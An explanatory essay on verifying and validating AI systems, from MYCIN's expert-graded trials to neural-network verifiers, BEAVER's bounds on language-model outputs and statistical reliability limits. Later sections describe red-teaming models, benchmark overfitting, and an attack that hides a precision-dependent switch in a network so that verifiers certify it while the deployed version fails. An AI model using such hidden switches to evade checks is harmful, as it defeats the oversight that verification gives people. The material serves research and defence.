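R1, a program that configured VAX computers, shows how much this can matter. Twelve human experts were to examine its work on batches of 50 orders until it was good enough. In practice the batches shrank to the last ten orders received, many of them trivial. After five batches the experts judged R1 ready for routine use. A year later, as Rushby recounts, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them.

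Even a large set of test cases can mislead if it has the wrong mixture. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, give the example of a program that predicts bankruptcies. About 95% to 98% of American firms survive any given year, so a program that always predicts survival will be right at least 95% of the time without predicting a single bankruptcy.

### The test oracle when experts disagree

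A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test output is correct. The division program has an easy oracle, which multiplies the quotient by the divisor, adds the remainder and compares the result with the dividend. For a program like MYCIN, finding an oracle is a large part of the problem.

Patient outcomes don't reliably show whether MYCIN's advice was correct, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong one. Identifying the organism later doesn't settle the question either. It may be a rare one that no specialist would have suspected, and then it's hard to say that the program should have. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts. *The Problem of Evaluation* concedes that this applied even if both turned out to be wrong.

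The meningitis study also included an objective measure of whether the treatment would have worked against the organism that laboratories eventually found. On its own, this measure rewards broad prescribing, which partly explains why the treatment actually given scored perfectly. The hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

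The experts often disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so it did not win a majority.

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later analysed how common this was. Two evaluators chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither side had a two-thirds majority. Letsinger looked for rival schools of thought and for differences in strictness, but neither explained much of the disagreement. In 37 of the 800 ratings, evaluators also contradicted themselves by rejecting a treatment identical to their own or rating identical treatments differently, perhaps because they were looking at the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

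Some agreement comes from luck, and statisticians correct for it with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. O'Keefe and O'Leary give an example in which a program and an expert sort 20 cases into three categories and agree on 13. Chance alone would produce 48.75% agreement, so κ is only 0.32, and with so few cases even that agreement could be luck. MYCIN's evaluators accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, or 53.5%. Two people who each accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time, which makes κ for the panel roughly 0.18.

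Rushby points out that if experts agree with one another only 70% of the time, no one should expect a program to agree with any one of them 90% of the time. MYCIN's developers had originally wanted 90% approval before releasing it for clinical use, but the blind study persuaded them that this target might be unrealistic.

The experts may also be a low standard for judging a program. Rushby reports an experiment on predicting students' grades at the University of Oregon, in which the judges' predictions had an average validity of 0.37. A formula that gave every piece of information the same weight reached 0.60, so a program that matched those judges perfectly would have predicted grades worse than the formula did.

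Some tasks are hard to do forwards but easy to do backwards, which gives testers a good oracle. Rushby's example is finding the fault in an electrical circuit from its symptoms. A tester can put a known fault into a mathematical model of the circuit, calculate the symptoms, give them to the program and see if it names the fault. This method depends on an accurate model, which engineers have for circuits but doctors did not have for patients with meningitis.

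### Turing tests for validity

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a human or a machine. MYCIN's evaluation borrowed the idea of hiding who had produced each answer. In *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation*, Knauf, Jantke and colleagues (1998) made it the basis of a general method. They accepted the criticism that Turing's test reveals nothing about a machine's inner intelligence, but thought it could show how a system compares with experts.

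The desired behaviour can be described as a set R of pairs, each consisting of an input and an acceptable output. One input can appear in several pairs, since a chess position may have several reasonable moves. An expert's knowledge is another set of input-output pairs. The expert is competent if all of those pairs are in R and they include at least one output for every input that R covers.

R serves the same purpose as the formal specification φ, except that nobody can inspect it. Knauf and colleagues therefore estimate R by pooling the knowledge of a team of experts. They conclude that validation can at best certify that a system is no less competent than a particular team.

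Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, turned this into a cycle of five steps.

1. Generate a manageable set of test inputs that covers the domain.
2. Have the experts and the system solve each test case, mix the answers, remove the names and have the experts rate all of them, including their own.
3. Calculate a validity between 0 and 1 for the system's answer to each test case.
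4. Combine these figures into scores for the whole system, for each kind of output and for each rule.
5. Find the "guilty" rules, whose answers the experts rated below some rival answer, and replace them.

The validity in step 3 is a weighted average of the experts' ratings, Σkcr / Σkc, where r is an expert's rating of the system's answer, c is how certain the expert felt and k is an estimate of the expert's competence on that case. If two equally certain experts give ratings of 1 and 0, and their competence is estimated at 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, the validity is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75.

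The estimate of competence uses some clever evidence, such as whether experts marked down their own answers when shown them anonymously. But it also depends on how the other experts rated those answers, so a specialist who is right when everyone else is wrong loses influence. Step 5 then moves the system towards the majority view. The method measures agreement with the panel carefully but can't detect when the panel is wrong.

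Comparison with human behaviour also suits only some programs. Knauf and colleagues note that for a routine calculation, behaving like a human would be a strong sign of a fault. A division program, for example, should not make mistakes as often as a person does.

### The specification hidden in the comparison

Meseguer and Preece replied in *Assessing the Role of Formal Specifications in Verification and Validation* that, strictly speaking, nobody can verify or validate anything without a specification. They argued that people who compare a program with human experts are relying on an unstated specification that the program should emulate those experts. Partridge and Wilks could accept the first point as a matter of definition, since they were not trying to verify anything. The second is harder to dismiss, because "behave like the experts" is a requirement, and a poor one until someone specifies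 which experts, on which cases and how closely. MYCIN's developers had to settle all of this before they could run their study. Meseguer and Preece add that even after a successful comparison, it may be unclear what the system does or may fail to do.

They also questioned the assumption that a specification has to come first. In the methods they favour, developers start with an informal description and refine it into a formal one while building the system. This greatly weakens the complaint about having to specify everything in advance. Partridge and Wilks had considered a similar proposal and counted it as a form of SAT because it still depends on a formal specification. They were probably right that the refining would never finish for language as a whole, but it may well finish for a narrower task or for one property of a broad task.

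Meanwhile, developers of expert systems had started using the word "verification" differently, for tools that searched a set of rules for contradictions, circular reasoning and rules that could never apply. Such a tool can establish a formal property of a formal model, which is verification in the narrow sense, but the property is weak. Meseguer and Preece point out that a consistent set of rules can still give totally wrong answers. Gonzalez and Barr (2000), in *Validation and verification of intelligent systems*, saw "great confusion" about what "verification" and "validation" meant and how they differed, even though people in the field agreed that every intelligent system in use needed both.

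### Loading an aircraft

Rushby offers a way out of the argument over whether AI programs have specifications, which is to divide the requirements into three kinds.

- Service requirements cover matters such as input and output formats, speed and the explanations that the program must give. Developers can state these as precisely as for any other software.
- Desired competency requirements set how well the program should perform, usually by comparison with people. They may have to stay vague.
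- Minimum competency requirements set how badly the program is allowed to perform. Developers can sometimes state these exactly, even when they cannot define good performance.

Rushby's example is AALPS, an expert system that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. An ideal plan is hard to define, and it is harder still to tell whether a given plan is ideal. But a separate program can check whether the aircraft would stay balanced. It calculates the centre of gravity at every stage, including when crews move heavy equipment during the flight and drop some loads by parachute.

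In an invented example of the check, an aircraft weighs 45 tonnes without cargo and balances at a reference point. It carries a 6-tonne vehicle and a 3-tonne vehicle, which leave one at a time by a ramp 10 metres behind that point. The centre of gravity must stay within 1 metre of the point. We can find it by multiplying each weight by its distance from the point (counting forward as positive), adding the results and dividing by the total weight.

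In plan A the heavy vehicle sits 3 metres behind the point and the light one 6 metres in front, and the heavy one leaves first. In plan B the heavy vehicle sits 3 metres in front and the light one 6 metres behind, and the light one leaves first.

| Stage | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles in place | 0 m | 0 m |
| First vehicle at the ramp | −0.78 m | −0.22 m |
| First vehicle gone | +0.38 m | +0.35 m |
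| Second vehicle at the ramp | −0.63 m | −1.18 m |
| Both vehicles gone | 0 m | 0 m |

Both plans balance perfectly at take-off, but plan B fails when the heavy vehicle reaches the ramp. While a vehicle rolls backwards, the centre of gravity moves steadily in one direction, so checking the start and end of each movement covers every position in between. The calculation is therefore a small proof that a particular plan satisfies a formal specification. This proof holds regardless of how AALPS found the plan, but only if the recorded weights are right, which is an assumption about the environment.

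An AALPS plan can pass the check and still be useless. A plan that leaves every vehicle on the ground keeps the aircraft balanced, just as the two opening assignments of the division program satisfied a specification that left out r < y. Somebody still has to judge whether the plans are useful, and that judgement can be as informal as Partridge and Wilks wanted. Rushby thought that precise minimum requirements, and evidence that programs met them, might decide whether people accepted AI software for critical work.

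### Benchmarks, expert grading and red-teaming

People still judge learned systems mostly by behaviour. The most common method is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

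Benchmarks simplify the oracle by settling in advance what counts as a right answer, which favours tasks that are easy to mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that high scores have not led to equally large economic effects partly for this reason and partly because developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmark itself. The scoring can also be faulty. Their research group, Epoch AI, reviews other people's benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that of eight benchmarks, Epoch graded one as "Verified" and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. "Verified" has another meaning here, which is that reviewers approved of the test.

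Epoch also ran a test closer to the MYCIN study. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric, according to Hong and colleagues. Epoch later repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

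The models that lead on benchmarks still fell short of what Epoch expects of its staff, which is a strong argument for expert grading. The exercise also supports Meseguer and Preece, because a rubric is a partial specification written for one task by someone who knows the job. The rubric applies only to that task and reflects only one employer's standards.

In red-teaming, testers, or programs acting for them, try to make the system misbehave. Rushby similarly suggested in 1988 treating tests of AI software as a search for circumstances in which it behaves badly. Spotting an implausible answer takes less expert time than grading a fairly good one, so testers can run many more tests. The oracle only has to recognise unacceptable behaviour, which experts may agree on even when they disagree about the best answer.

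OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers and with computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. It says the model caused fewer outcomes at odds with what people intended on those tasks than any other leading model it tested. Because of how the tasks were chosen, this result is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often such outcomes occur in ordinary use. That estimate would require tasks drawn from ordinary use, and a great many of them if failures are rare.

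## Proving properties of trained networks

Tests and expert grading reveal little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. A proof can cover those too, so some researchers try to verify trained networks in the narrow sense. They accept that nobody can specify everything a network should do, and look for particular properties they can state, much as Rushby looked for minimum requirements for a loading plan.

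### The Verified AI programme

Seshia and colleagues call this goal Verified AI. They list five challenges, illustrate them mostly with self-driving cars, and offer a proposal for each.

| Challenge | Why learning makes it harder | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything that matters in city traffic, and a model that allows any behaviour at all produces mostly false alarms | Find assumptions about the surroundings that are enough for safety, monitor them while the system runs, and learn models of people from data |
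| Writing the specification | Tasks such as recognising people have no formal definition | Specify the whole system precisely, and infer an approximate specification for the learned part |
| Modelling the system | A network has thousands of parameters or more, and some systems go on learning in use | Replace the network with a simpler abstraction, and have the learner explain its outputs |
| Computing the answer | Most tools answer yes or no, but the requirements and surroundings also involve quantities and probabilities | Build tools that handle both, and generate test and training data at random within formal constraints |
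| Designing for correctness | Ordinary training does not aim at a formal specification | Build components from examples in a way that makes them meet one, and combine checks during design with checks in use |

The boldest proposal concerns specifications. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible to write a formal specification for some learned components, and suggest that nobody may need one. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. They can write this requirement without defining a pedestrian, and it applies whether or not the car uses machine learning.

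The first proposal would turn the environment model into assumptions that the car can check. Suppose a safety proof relies on the assumption that no nearby vehicle is going faster than 150 km/h. The car can measure the speeds around it and slow down or warn the driver as soon as the assumption fails. By 2017, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

Most researchers have worked on the smaller problem of proving a property of one trained network with fixed weights. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, found only a few methods that dealt with training or data preparation.

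### A network with two hidden units

The property that researchers try to prove most often is robustness. A change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel it, and a robustness property rules this out in the neighbourhood of one chosen input, x*. It requires that

label(x) = label(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x − x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs. People often measure it as the largest change in any single input value, so every pixel of a photograph may change by up to ε at once.

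A very small network shows how the proofs work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each within 0.1 of 0.5, and computes

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = 0.3 − h1 − h2
```

ReLU is the most common non-linear function in neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so a unit such as h1 is either active, passing its input on, or inactive. Let y be the score of the correct label minus the score of the only other label, so the network is right when y is positive. When x1 and x2 are both 0.5, y is 0.3. The network is robust around that point if y stays positive for all x1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. In the verification question, S is the three equations, E is this range of inputs and φ is y > 0.

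The method that takes the least computation calculates the range of possible values at each step through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.2. Therefore y is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is correct, but it doesn't settle whether y can be negative.

The bound is loose because h1 reaches 0.2 only when x2 is 0.4, while h2 reaches 0.2 only when x2 is 0.6. The calculation keeps each unit's range but not their dependence on the same inputs, so it includes a combination that can't occur.

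A method that needs more computation splits the problem into cases according to which units are active. Within each case the network is a linear formula, and its minimum is easy to find.

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | y is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.3 − x1 + x2 | 0.1 |
| Inactive | Active | 1.3 − x1 − x2 | 0.1 |
| Active | Active | 1.3 − 2x1 | 0.1 |

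The four cases cover every input, so y is never below 0.1 and the network is robust at this point. In the last row x2 cancels out, a connection that the ranges did not capture.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

The interval method is sound, because the true values always lie inside the computed range. A positive lower bound would therefore have proved the network robust. But the method is incomplete, since it failed to prove something true. It needs little more computation than one pass through the network. Intervals are a simple case of abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation from the 1970s. According to Urban and Miné, aircraft makers use an analyser based on this theory to check C programs of up to a few million lines, with very few false alarms.

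Splitting on the units is both sound and complete for a network like this one. If we had asked whether y always exceeds 0.2, splitting would have found a counterexample, such as x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5, where y is 0.1. The interval method gives a lower bound of −0.1 for both questions, so we can't tell from its failure whether the property is false.

Modern tools combine the two approaches in branch and bound. They first compute a bound that takes little computation, then split only where it isn't tight enough. This bound is usually tighter than the one from plain intervals. For example, if a unit's input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its output is at most half the input plus 0.1. Adding this limit for h1 to the same limit for h2 shows that h1 + h2 is at most x1 − 0.3. So y is at least 0.6 − x1, which is never below 0. This improves on the −0.1 from plain intervals but still allows y to be exactly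 0.

The tool then splits on h1. If h1 is inactive, h2 alone can lower y by at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.1 and this branch needs no further work. If h1 is active, the bound is still 0, so the tool splits on h2 as well. It finishes with three cases instead of four.

Saving one case hardly matters here, but with more units the savings determine whether the proof finishes. Each unit that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases. Twenty such units give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Urban and Miné note that the problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect anyone to find a method that is fast on every network. One can write a logic puzzle as a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

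A unit adds no cases if its input can't change sign within the range. If the example had a unit ReLU(x1 + x2), its input would always be positive, so it wouldn't need a case split. The difficulty of verification therefore depends more on the number of undecided units, whose inputs can change sign, than on the size of the network. One research team wrote a program that converts a network into one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify because more of its units are undecided. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify.

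### From three hidden units to a competition

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published the first method for verifying neural networks in 2010, and tried it on a network with three hidden units. In later work they handled up to 20 hidden units.

The best-known result came in 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a turn to the left. One property they checked is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict.

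This is much more useful than robustness around a single point, because it covers every situation within a large region. Reluplex took several hours to do the verification, and over two days in one case. Its successor, Marabou, could verify each of the ACAS Xu benchmarks within an hour. By 2026, MathWorks had published a software tutorial on the problem, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

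VNN-COMP is an annual competition for such tools. Its organisers describe the 2025 round in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Seven tools competed on 25 varied sets of problems, with a six-hour limit for each set. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, so guessing was not worthwhile.

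| Problem set | What the tools had to prove | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | Two safety conditions hold in every state within bounds | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | The network gives suitable advice throughout a region | 5 | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 |
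| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | The label stays the same under small changes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million |
| VGG-16 image classifier | The label stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change | 150,528 | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, but a larger network isn't always harder to verify. If only one pixel may change, the input can vary in few ways, even for a network with 138 million parameters. The transformers were much smaller, but their verification problems were chosen to be difficult. The designers had cut the transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers then removed the problems that an older method could solve easily.

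The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. The judges found no wrong answers among them. The tool uses branch and bound with linear bounds like those in the small example, computed on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues say that the best tools are converging on this design.

Verifiers may have bugs, so the competition included problems in which the designers had hidden a counterexample that ordinary searches tend to miss. Any tool that reported a proof on one of these problems was probably unsound. In the long run, the organisers want tools to output proofs that another program can check.

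One competitor, NNV, could also fall back on a statistical method that suits larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so it is not verification in the narrow sense. The same is true of randomised smoothing, which assesses a network from its outputs on many randomly altered copies of an input.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Training does not produce anything like the invariant in the division proof. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make up for this by working out what algorithm the weights implement.

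Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. Gross and colleagues instead worked out how the networks find the largest number, and used that explanation to prove a lower bound on accuracy with less computation. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

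The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. It looked like noise and did little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for its worst possible effect at every step, and these worst cases add up. The task, finding the largest number, also had an exact definition. Most of what people want from a language model has no exact definition of accuracy that a proof could use.

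### Bounds on what a language model will write

Large language models have billions of parameters and choose their words partly at random, so the methods above don't suit them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes one prompt and splits the model's possible responses into cases.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one accordingly. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The specification is a program that accepts or rejects a finished response. Wadhwa and colleagues call this program an oracle. BEAVER calculates bounds on P, the probability that the oracle will accept the model's response.

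BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to find out what could come next. It passes finished responses to the oracle. The lower bound on P is the total probability of the responses accepted so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those rejected.

Suppose someone asks a model for a private email address. With probability 0.7 the model writes "No" and stops, and with probability 0.2 it begins with "Sure". Other beginnings share the remaining 0.1. The oracle accepts "No", so P is between 0.7 and 1. BEAVER then extends "Sure" and finds that the real address follows with probability 0.9. The oracle rejects these responses, which have a total probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so P is between 0.7 and 0.82. If the developer requires P to be at least 0.9, the prompt has already failed, even though BEAVER hasn't explored the remaining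 0.12 of the probability.

The bounds are sound at every step. BEAVER stops when no unexplored response, finished or unfinished, has a probability above a given tolerance, also written ε, or when its budget runs out. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

This limits each unexplored response separately but not their total. With ε at 0.001, 300 unexplored beginnings could together hold 30% of the probability. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts for each task. On a test for toxic language with the same ε, the gap between the bounds averaged 22% to 39%, depending on the model. Part of the gap arises because BEAVER skips unlikely tokens to save time and adds their probability to the upper bound.

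A wide gap between the bounds can still be enough for a verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if P was at least 0.9 and risky otherwise. On the toxicity test, BEAVER showed that 281 of the 300 prompts were risky for Google's Gemma 3 12B, while a random-sampling method could show this for only 52. On a test for insecure code, the bounds were too wide to classify between 120 and 161 prompts per model.

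A "safe" prompt may therefore still produce a forbidden response one time in ten. This is a weak standard for a service with millions of users, but a stricter one would leave more prompts undecided. To prove that a forbidden response never appears, BEAVER has to explore every possible response, because any unexplored one could be forbidden.

The other limits are also considerable. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the bounds hold only when tokens are sampled directly from the model's own probabilities. The toxicity oracle was another trained network, so the result concerns that network's output for the text. The most important limit is that the environment model contains a single prompt. A robustness proof covers infinitely many inputs near a given image, whereas BEAVER covers one input and most of its possible outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results to other prompts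 by sampling, so that part of the guarantee is statistical.

### Robustness and recognising pedestrians

A network that labels every image "pedestrian" satisfies every robustness property, because no change to the input changes its label. A proof of robustness therefore needs to be combined with evidence from testing that the labels are right.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, could not find any claim about the safety of a self-driving car that robustness around individual images would support. Nobody can list the images that a car will encounter, so nobody can choose the right ones to prove robustness around. The usual measures of distance between images also match human vision poorly, so two pictures at the same distance from an original can look very different from each other. An attacker also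 doesn't need to make subtle changes, because covering up a stop sign works too.

The neighbourhoods in the proofs can also be extremely small. One VNN-COMP problem set, about a camera moving through a room, includes a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Defenders of verification can reply that robustness is only one of many properties. The competition included networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and one property was that the estimate moves in the right direction when certain readings change. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes languages for stating requirements on a robot's behaviour over time, such as that it keeps returning to each of two offices and never enters the conference room while people are using it. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that one can in principle state useful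 properties for the part of a car that plans its movements. They doubt this for vision, which may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety.

They also point out that ACAS Xu had such good specifications because its networks replaced a large table that engineers had already built by conventional means, so the required behaviour was known before training began. This makes the result less encouraging than it looks, because people need learning most for tasks where no such table exists.

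Another way to get closer to proving properties about pedestrians is to verify the vision network together with a generator, a second network that produces its images. One VNN-COMP problem set does this for a camera facing a vehicle ahead. The generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces an image. The vision network estimates the distance from that image. The tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every combination of the five numbers within a small range.

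A driver would care about this property, and it has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate. If that network never generates fog, or a vehicle lying on its side, the proof doesn't apply to them. The designers of the early-warning system at Thule had the same problem when they left the moon out of their model. I think the method is real progress in stating the property, but it moves the difficulty into the environment model.

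### Rounding errors in the deployed network

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and inputs as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Urban and Miné warn that complete methods typically guarantee soundness only for the real-number calculation.

The difference can be large. In single precision, a common format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision the same sum gives 1. The order of operations matters too. In double precision 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the software and how many inputs it processes at once.

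Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit that computes a sum like the ones above. The result of the sum determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. One version was right on 98.11% of test images in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor, was right on 98.11% when it processed ten images at once and 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

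Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, including two that the competition winner builds on. Every verifier missed the switch that depended on precision and the hardest of the switches that depended on the order of addition, although the second of these never went off in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. The verifiers may have been right about the real-number network, which differs from the network that would run.

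Earlier attacks were narrower. Szász and colleagues explain that an attack by Jia and Rinard works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision, while an attack by Zombori and colleagues exploits rounding errors inside the verifier.

Somebody has to build such a switch on purpose, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. For networks without one, a safety margin helps a great deal. In the small example, y ≥ 0.1 and rounding would change y by less than a millionth, so the conclusion still holds. But a margin does not protect against a deliberate switch, and people often download networks from strangers.

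Even without an attacker, rounding affects results that come very close to the limit. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, first strictly and then accepting counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking the property. With the looser scoring, the number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples rose from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 0 to 19 for another.

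The software around a network can also fail. Bloomfield and colleagues ran a standard bug-finding tool on the code of YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in images. They found memory leaks, and errors that might cause the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. A proof about the intended weights would not apply if the program loaded different ones.

Szász and colleagues describe a case in which the rounding problem is solvable, though they don't offer a verifier that solves it. If the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding, and its interval bounds will hold for the real machine. The proof covers only that configuration, so anyone who changes the processor, the software library or the number of inputs per batch may have to run the verifier again.

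## Replacing proof with a bound on the probability of failure

Some researchers propose to verify learned systems statistically, through testing. They aim to show, at a stated confidence, that a system breaks its specification with a probability below some number p for a stated distribution of inputs, rather than prove that it never does. They propose this because testing works on networks of any size, and a test run on the same machine and software as the finished system includes the effects of rounding errors.

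The distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. It replaces the environment model E, which describes only which inputs can occur. The specification does not change, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure.

Statistical testing is verification only in the looser engineering sense, because a test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of approving a system that fails more often than the bound allows.

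### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, p is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One failure among the 3,000 tests raises the 95% bound to about 0.16%.

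The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, in which a system that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The probability that a particular system meets the bound also depends on what was known about it before the tests.

The formula doesn't depend on the system's size or design, so a language model with billions of parameters needs no more tests than the division program. For example, BEAVER's deterministic bounds for single prompts showed that 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky for Gemma 3 12B. If those 300 prompts are a random sample from a larger collection, then at 95% confidence, at least 90% of the collection is risky for that model.

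The same sample size gives a much weaker certificate of safety. If all 300 prompts had been safe, up to 1% of the collection could still be risky.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft makers often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, recalls that the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim to have met this requirement. By the 3/n rule, supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

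The requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the probability that at least one of them fails is higher.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait for a first failure. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours, which is more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

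Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with the observer's earlier beliefs. If the observer starts with no relevant beliefs, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t + t₀) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe that before testing starts.

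The problem is less extreme for cars. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far, and for how long, self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Its benchmarks are the American rates for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The times assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

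| What the test drive should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

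The first row follows from the 3/n bound, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. For comparison, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. At that scale, statistical testing is therefore practical for reported crashes but not for deaths.

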